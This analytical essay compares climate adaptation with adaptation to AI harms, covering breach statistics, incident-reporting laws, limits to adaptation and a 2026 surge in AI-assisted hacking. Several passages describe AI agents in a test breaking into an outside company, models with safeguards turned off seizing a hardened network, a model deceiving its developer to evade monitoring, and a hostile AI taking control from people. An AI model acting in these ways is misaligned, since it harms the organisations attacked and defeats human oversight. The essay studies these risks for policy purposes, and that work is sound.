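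National preparedness indices cover many countries at once but mostly combine measures of inputs and processes. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index scores 174 economies on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. A country with a high score is probably better placed to use AI, but the score is weaker evidence of whether its hospitals could withstand an attack. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, a similar index for epidemics, ranked the United States first and the UK second for preparedness, and both then had more Covid deaths per head than most rich countries. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found in 2023 that, after adjusting for age and uncounted deaths, higher-scoring countries generally did do better, though the United States was an exception. Such an index can therefore be informative overall and still be badly wrong about a particular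 country.

Recovery time is closer to an outcome. After criminals attacked Ireland's health service with ransomware in May 2021, the service needed about four months to restore all its servers. Evaluators can use this measure without knowing whether the attackers used AI. Attacks on any one hospital are too rare to show a trend, but a hospital can run a drill to time how long it takes to restore its records from backups.

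Drills give AI policy an advantage over climate policy, because a hospital can hire people to attack its computer systems, while a town can't create a flood to test its wall. The Bank of England has run realistic attack tests on British financial firms since 2014, and EU law now requires many large financial firms to undergo one at least every three years. That is far too infrequent for AI risks, since models change every few months.

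A health ministry could test the same sample of hospitals every year with two attackers, one using an old model and one using the best model available. With invented figures, the share of hospitals that the attackers broke into might look like this:

| Year | Attackers use a 2026 model | Attackers use the year's best model |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60% | 60% |
| 2027 | 40% | 65% |
| 2028 | 25% | 70% |

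The middle column keeps the hazard fixed, like a comparison of two floods of the same depth, and shows that the hospitals' defences are improving. The last column shows that patients are still less safe, so both figures are needed. The method has limits, since nobody can stage mass unemployment. A ministry would also have to contain the tests carefully, since the Hugging Face break-in started as a cybersecurity evaluation.

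### What Japan's breach reports show

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). The daily rate rose from fewer than seven to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

The number of reports is the number of attacks multiplied by the share that succeed, the share of victims who notice, and the share of those who tell the regulator. The eightfold increase could come from eight times as many attacks against unchanged defences. It could also come from ten times as many attacks against defences that had cut the success rate by a fifth, which would mean that adaptation was working, or from four times as many attacks with victims twice as likely to notice. One break-in at a shared supplier can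 also lead hundreds of its customers to file reports.

Such a large and sudden jump very probably reflects more attacks. It is much weaker evidence about how well Japanese companies are defending themselves, because the regulator doesn't count failed attacks.

How much AI contributes to the harm is also uncertain. A company's records may show what an intruder did without showing whether a person or a model chose each step. Even when investigators find that criminals used AI, they might have succeeded without it. Climate scientists estimate how much warming contributed to a heatwave by simulating the weather with and without the extra greenhouse gases, but nobody has an equivalent model of crime without AI. A rough substitute would be to compare systems where current AI tools help attackers a great deal with systems where they help little, and see whether attacks increased only on the first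 group.

### What incident reports will and will not reveal

Breach reports come from victims, whereas new laws in California and New York require reports from AI developers. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

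Officials should learn from these reports about events that only a developer can see, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. But California's narrow definition of an incident covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

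By that definition, the Hugging Face break-in, the best-known AI incident of the year, may not have required a report. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. The deception clause might apply, but it excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and lawyers could dispute whether a cybersecurity test was such an evaluation. Many smaller incidents will also fall outside the definition.

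The reports will also reveal little about adaptation. They mostly record failures at the developer's end of Bernardi and colleagues' causal chain, before the rest of society has had to defend itself. They won't include the case of a clinic that lost its records to a criminal using a small company's freely downloadable model. They also won't include attacks that a hospital stopped, which would show its defences working.

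Privacy regulators could easily improve some of this by adding questions to their breach forms about whether there were signs of AI use, which model the attackers used, how long recovery took, and which defence stopped the attack from spreading. Victims will often answer that they don't know, but the share who do know would be useful information. Regulators could also ask a random sample of organisations about failed attacks, to estimate what share of attacks succeed.

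California will publish anonymised summaries of its reports each year, starting in January 2027. The first may contain hardly any incidents, because so few developers are covered and the threshold is so high. A low number could mean the models are behaving well, developers are missing problems, or most of the harm is too small or too far from the developer to count.

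## Harms that cannot be adapted to, and other differences between climate change and AI

Money, planning and indicators help only where some defence exists. Some climate harms have no defence, and others have one that the people in danger can't get. Climate researchers call both situations limits to adaptation. Similar limits for AI would restrict how far societies can rely on adapting to it.

### Soft and hard limits

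A community reaches a soft limit to adaptation when ways to protect it exist but are out of reach, usually because it lacks money or competent government. It reaches a hard limit when no adaptation could prevent the harm. *The report calls for accelerated actions to bridge funding gap*, Down To Earth's article on the IPCC's latest synthesis report, gives similar definitions and says the IPCC report challenges the "myth of endless adaptation".

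The IPCC lists small farmers among those facing a soft limit to adaptation. A maize farmer in Malawi might save her crop in a drought with a well and a pump, but she can't afford them and no bank will lend her the money. Some warm-water coral reefs have reached a hard limit. Corals lose the algae that feed them when the water stays too hot, and nobody can cool a tropical sea without cooling the climate.

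The IPCC's 2022 summary expects more limits as the world warms:

| Warming | What reaches a limit | Kind of limit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | Some small farmers and households on low-lying coasts | Soft | Medium |
| Today's level | Some coral reefs, coastal wetlands, rainforests, and polar and mountain ecosystems | Hard | High |
| Above 1.5°C | Fresh water on small islands and in regions that depend on melting snow and glaciers | Possibly hard | Medium |
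| 2°C | Several staple crops in many growing areas, especially in the tropics | Soft | High |
| 3°C | Some ways of managing water | Soft in many regions, hard in parts of Europe | Medium |

A soft limit can still be hard to overcome. If a sea wall costs more than an island state collects in taxes, the state is little better off than if nobody knew how to build one. Adaptation also fails to prevent some harm long before it reaches either kind of limit, and the IPCC finds that most measures against floods and droughts work less well as warming increases.

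### How limits became an argument for mitigation

The Malawian farmer's soft limit is mainly an argument for adaptation finance, because emissions cuts would barely change her weather for decades. More finance can't save a reef from water that is too hot, so a hard limit is an argument for mitigation.

Research on the limits of adaptation strengthened the case for emissions cuts, although Gore had feared that talk of adaptation would weaken it. Anyone who plans a defence has to find out how much heat or flooding it can withstand, and the findings gave advocates of emissions cuts specific losses to point to. For example, Tillerson's "we'll adapt to that" is harder to defend when an island is running out of fresh water.

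Limits to adaptation also matter for compensation. Mechler (2020) reviews the evidence on these limits for the UN debate on loss and damage, which has remained vague about what it covers and how it relates to adaptation. A hard limit provides one fairly clear boundary, because no adaptation project could have prevented the harm beyond it.

The world now seems likely to pass 1.5°C of warming, at least for a time, as it does in the AD-MERGE scenarios. Scientists call the period above 1.5°C an overshoot if temperatures later fall back below it.

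The table of limits suggests that mitigation is still useful, because different systems reach their limits at different temperatures. In a 2018 report, the IPCC projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 percent at 1.5°C and by more than 99 percent at 2°C. *Notes from the other existential risk* says many people came to see the 1.5°C target as a cliff edge, although the science described many separate thresholds.

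If warming overshoots 1.5°C, some losses, such as those from melting glaciers, would be irreversible even if temperatures later came back down. Burning forests and thawing permafrost would also release more greenhouse gases, which would make the return to 1.5°C harder. The IPCC expects a shorter and smaller overshoot to do less harm. Overshoot therefore increases the need for adaptation without reducing the value of each emissions cut.

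### Which AI harms have hard limits

Adaptation to some AI harms already has hard limits, though on a small scale. In 2020 a hacker put patients' therapy notes from the Finnish clinic Vastaamo online, and nothing can make such notes private again. No AI was involved, but AI-assisted hackers could do the same. The clinic could have protected the notes better before the theft, so the limit applies only to what Bernardi and colleagues call remedy, the last stage in their chain of harm.

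A reef has no such earlier stage, because the heat reaches it whatever anyone does locally. Most AI harms require somebody to use a system and succeed, or a system to act dangerously and get away with it. It is therefore more useful to ask at which stage the options run out:

| Harm | Options afterwards | Options beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware shuts down a hospital's computers | Restore records from backups | Install updates and restrict access |
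| Hackers publish therapy notes | None that restores privacy | Encrypt the notes and delete old ones |
| AI rapidly displaces many workers | Income support and retraining | Set up and fund both in advance |
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Treatment and vaccines for survivors | Screen DNA orders and stockpile masks |
| A hostile AI system takes control from people | Perhaps none | Keep people in charge of weapons, power grids and the system's own computers |

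Delay can make a manageable harm much harder to manage. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of job losses that cause mass discontent and then political instability, which would be more difficult to deal with than the early stages of automation. A government can pay for retraining in an orderly country, but may be unable to if public order breaks down.

### When there is no second attempt

The most serious argument against relying on adaptation to AI concerns harms that would leave nobody able to learn from them:

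1. Societies learn to adapt mostly from harm that has already happened.
2. After mass death or a permanent loss of control to AI, people could not apply the lesson.
3. Defences against such harms must therefore work the first time and every time after that.
4. Nobody can be confident that they will, so prevention has to come first.

Engineers learned where to put crumple zones partly by studying crashes, and they could use those lessons because each crash left plenty of people alive to redesign the cars. If a society faces a 1 percent chance of an irreversible disaster every year, it has about a 40 percent chance of suffering one within 50 years. Defences that improve only after such a disaster would not lower that risk, because the improvements would come too late.

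The usual reply is that people can still strengthen defences at earlier stages. Bernardi and colleagues suggest keeping AI out of certain high-stakes decisions until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new medicines. They also suggest audits, protection for whistleblowers, and human approval for some decisions. A 2023 bill in the US Congress would have required such approval for launching nuclear weapons. If an attack has to get past three independent defences and each fails one time in ten, all three fail one time in a thousand.

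People can also learn from near misses. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, but it showed that agents in a test could attack an outside company. Such lessons weaken the first premise only if somebody acts on them. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how the initial shock gave way to the counter-argument that the guardrails had been deliberately off, and then to other news.

The reply works better for an engineered virus than for a hostile superintelligence. A virus can't look for a way round a country's stock of masks, although its designer might. A system far more capable than people could look for one weakness that all the defences share. The chance of failure might then be closer to one in ten than one in a thousand.

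Bernardi and colleagues' remedy for loss of control has a similar problem. They suggest that government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from power, much as competition authorities stop companies from harming consumers, but this assumes the agencies still have the power to do so. Bernardi and colleagues also describe how people could lose control gradually, as AI systems produce work too complicated for people to check and institutions turn to AI auditors. A rule requiring human approval would then still be in force, but the human would approve whatever the auditor recommended.

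Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to prevent the capabilities that could lead to these outcomes. It is not a good reason to neglect the earlier links, because cutting a 10 percent chance of disaster to 5 percent would be a large benefit. It also has little bearing on harms that a society can survive and study, which include most hacking.

### AI-assisted hacking in autumn 2026

In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that in late September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not yet risen comparably. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

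Attackers were using AI agents to run software designed to test a network's defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that they used cheap open models or bought access from illegal resellers. The agents worked quickly, searched exhaustively and cost little to run. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

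The attacks exploited old weaknesses, such as a forgotten access key. The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, so these attacks were far from a hard limit to adaptation. *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026) blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. A small clinic with no security staff may face a soft limit, but a large company that could afford the updates and didn't install them was negligent.

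The NCSC's finding covers only the attacks the agency knows about. Current tools are easy to detect, so its evidence could be missing stealthier attacks. The agency warned that future tools might be designed primarily for stealth.

A test published a week later gives a better idea of what stronger models can do. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated company network that AISI built with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The NCSC helped review its design. The two OpenAI models had to gain administrative control of the research section without being told how. Both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

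According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models cracked the range by forming and testing hypotheses about its hardened services and building their own tools. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. One important Windows protection was off, the systems lacked the latest updates, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Unlike most real companies' networks, this one was also small and had no cloud services.

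The test doesn't contradict the NCSC's November finding, because most of the real attackers were using weaker models against worse defences. But it does make that finding a poor guide to 2027. If open models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, criminals could have a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra that year, without the safeguards. The NCSC responded to the rapid progress during the test period by publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that this progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

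The test also doesn't establish a hard limit, because it left out the people who would normally watch for intruders. A useful next test would add a good security team and measure how often the models still got in.

### Published comparisons of climate and AI governance

A 2026 article in Resources, the magazine of the American research institute Resources for the Future, draws four lessons for AI from energy and climate policy:

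- Even a small chance of catastrophe justifies strong policy, as the economist Martin Weitzman argued about warming.
- Communities accept big projects more readily if they have a say and share the benefits. Local opposition has reportedly halted or delayed about $156 billion of American data centre investment.
- Governments should invest some of the industry's profits for the public, as Alaska and Norway have done with oil money.
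- Governments should plan for job losses before they happen, for example with wage insurance and training.

Only the lesson about catastrophe is mainly about prevention. Planning for job losses is adaptation, while local benefits and public funds are ways to share the gains from AI. Sharing the gains might make people more willing to accept the industry, but it wouldn't make a dangerous model safer.

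*Notes from the other existential risk* lists several ways the comparison between AI and climate change fails. AI has a handful of leading developers, while climate change has billions of emitters. AI's benefits are also larger and more actively pursued, and AI safety advocates have less scientific agreement behind them and less time to build it.

The two pieces disagree about how to win support. *Resources* begins with existential risk and expresses hope that policymakers will treat Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning shot. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that climate advocates relied too heavily on fear, which led to denial and helplessness. It also questions whether a crisis is enough without a popular movement and policies ready to adopt, citing Hurricane Sandy and Pakistan's 2022 floods as disasters that changed too little. Both could be partly right, because the best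 reason for a policy may not be the one that wins votes.

*Resources* says AI companies have pushed for years for federal action to reduce risk, but *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that talk of a race with China suits American developers who want to avoid strict rules. The 2025 lobbying record supports each view for some companies and some bills.

The most important disagreement between Resources and *Notes from the other existential risk* is about thresholds. Resources compares superintelligence to a genie that won't go back into its bottle, which implies one irreversible step. *Notes* questions whether anyone can identify a moment when AI suddenly becomes dangerous. Societies may have many chances to adjust if *Notes* is right, but if Resources is, adaptation may come too late even if people have learned from smaller harms.

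### Speed

AI is changing much faster than the climate. The IPCC's *Climate Change 2007* (2007) projected that adaptation would succeed more often when change is slow, and suggested that people might adjust even to a major rise in sea level if it took many centuries. AI's speed therefore strengthens the case for restrictions that delay the spread of dangerous capabilities.

One argument for adaptation in climate policy is that emissions cuts take a long time to bring benefits. This argument does not apply when a developer withholds an AI model, because doing so limits the model's spread at once.

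Overall, fast change favours prevention over adaptation, but it can also motivate people to adapt. The IPCC noted that slow change may not motivate people to pay for precautions without some dramatic event. Hospital managers who saw attacks rise within months of an official warning have a clearer reason to act than a town planning for the sea level of 2100.

### Few developers and billions of emitters

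A government can inspect a few AI laboratories more easily than every car and boiler in the world, which also favours prevention. This contrast is easy to exaggerate, because climate policy could act on fuel producers too. The Carbon Majors project linked 57 producers to 80 percent of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement between 2016 and 2022, and they were not easy to regulate despite being so few.

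Partial compliance also achieves less with AI restrictions than with emissions cuts. If countries responsible for nine-tenths of emissions cut them to zero and the rest carry on, the world still avoids most of the warming. But a dangerous AI capability becomes available to everyone if even one of ten laboratories publishes it. Prevention therefore needs nearly complete coverage, which becomes less likely as more organisations learn to build comparable models. The small number of developers is a good reason to restrict the newest capabilities, but it doesn't help much with those that have already spread.

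### Opponents who respond

Adaptation to deliberate misuse of AI is less durable than adaptation to weather, because criminals study defences and adjust their attacks. A phishing filter that works this year may fail next year. This favours defences that don't depend on predicting the attack, such as offline backups. Criminals may also leave a well-defended hospital alone and attack a poorer one, which is a form of shifting vulnerability.

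Criminals also respond to prevention. The illegal resellers the NCSC mentioned exist partly because developers control who can use their models. The threat of prison can also deter criminals, which gives societies a form of adaptation to AI that they lack for weather. Overall, the presence of intelligent opponents strengthens the case for prevention somewhat, but by less than the comparison with a sea wall suggests.

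### Benefits from the source of the hazard

*Notes from the other existential risk* says nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, whereas AI's promised benefits make restraint much harder to argue for. This understates the benefits of fossil fuels, which have powered hospitals and been used to make fertiliser. A more important difference is that clean energy can replace much of what fossil fuels do. Solar panels can supply the same electricity as a coal plant without emitting carbon dioxide.

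Often there is no safer substitute for an AI ability, because the same ability is both useful and dangerous. Finding software flaws, for example, helps both defenders and attackers. Large benefits therefore favour adaptation over broad restrictions. Narrow restrictions, such as giving defenders early access, are easier to justify, and large benefits are not a reason to build a system that nobody can control.

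### Weaker scientific agreement

Climate scientists agree that emissions cause warming, but AI researchers disagree about whether loss of control is likely, and they have no long record of measurements to settle the question. This uncertainty makes expensive restrictions harder to justify and favours measures that are useful whichever forecast proves right.

Resources would respond that uncertainty about a catastrophe is a reason for stronger policy. That is reasonable, but it doesn't determine how strict the policy should be, because people who disagree about the chance of disaster will also disagree about what reducing it is worth. The history of climate policy suggests that agreement would help less than one might hope, since governments kept delaying emissions cuts long after scientists broadly agreed.

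Disagreement also varies between harms. Security agencies can observe AI-assisted attacks and update their advice within weeks, but evidence of a takeover by a superintelligence would come too late to settle the argument about whether it would happen.

### AI as a tool of its own defence

Unlike global warming, AI can help people defend themselves against the harms it causes. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that AI is helping people find and repair software flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, repaired more than a thousand flaws in October.

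Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI agents help attackers more than defenders for now. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when a break-in works, while a defender's agent may get no clear sign of success. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a mistaken repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Someone therefore has to approve each risky action and take responsibility for it. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarising reports of new threats, while continuing to improve security in the traditional way.

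The use of AI for defence therefore supports adaptation, and is a reason to oppose restrictions that also keep defenders from using good models. This argument is strongest for finding and repairing flaws before release, when a mistake does less damage than it would on a live network. It is much weaker for loss of control, because an AI auditor offers little protection if people have no good reason to trust it.

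### Released weights and committed warming

Published model weights are the closest AI equivalent to the sea-level rise that past emissions have made unavoidable. The effects of capabilities that nobody has developed can still be avoided, which favours prevention before release.

The danger from published weights may grow over time. AISI pointed out that better supporting software, larger budgets or human guidance could have improved the models' results in its test, and criminals could use the same means to get more out of a model they already have. A government that permits the release of weights because today's users can do little harm with them should also consider what later users may do.

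Unlike sea level, this commitment can also shrink. Once software makers have repaired the flaws a model can find and their customers have installed the updates, the model is less useful to hackers. Repairs and updates can't counter every capability, though. If a model can explain how to make a dangerous virus, the instructions will stay useful for as long as people remain vulnerable to it.
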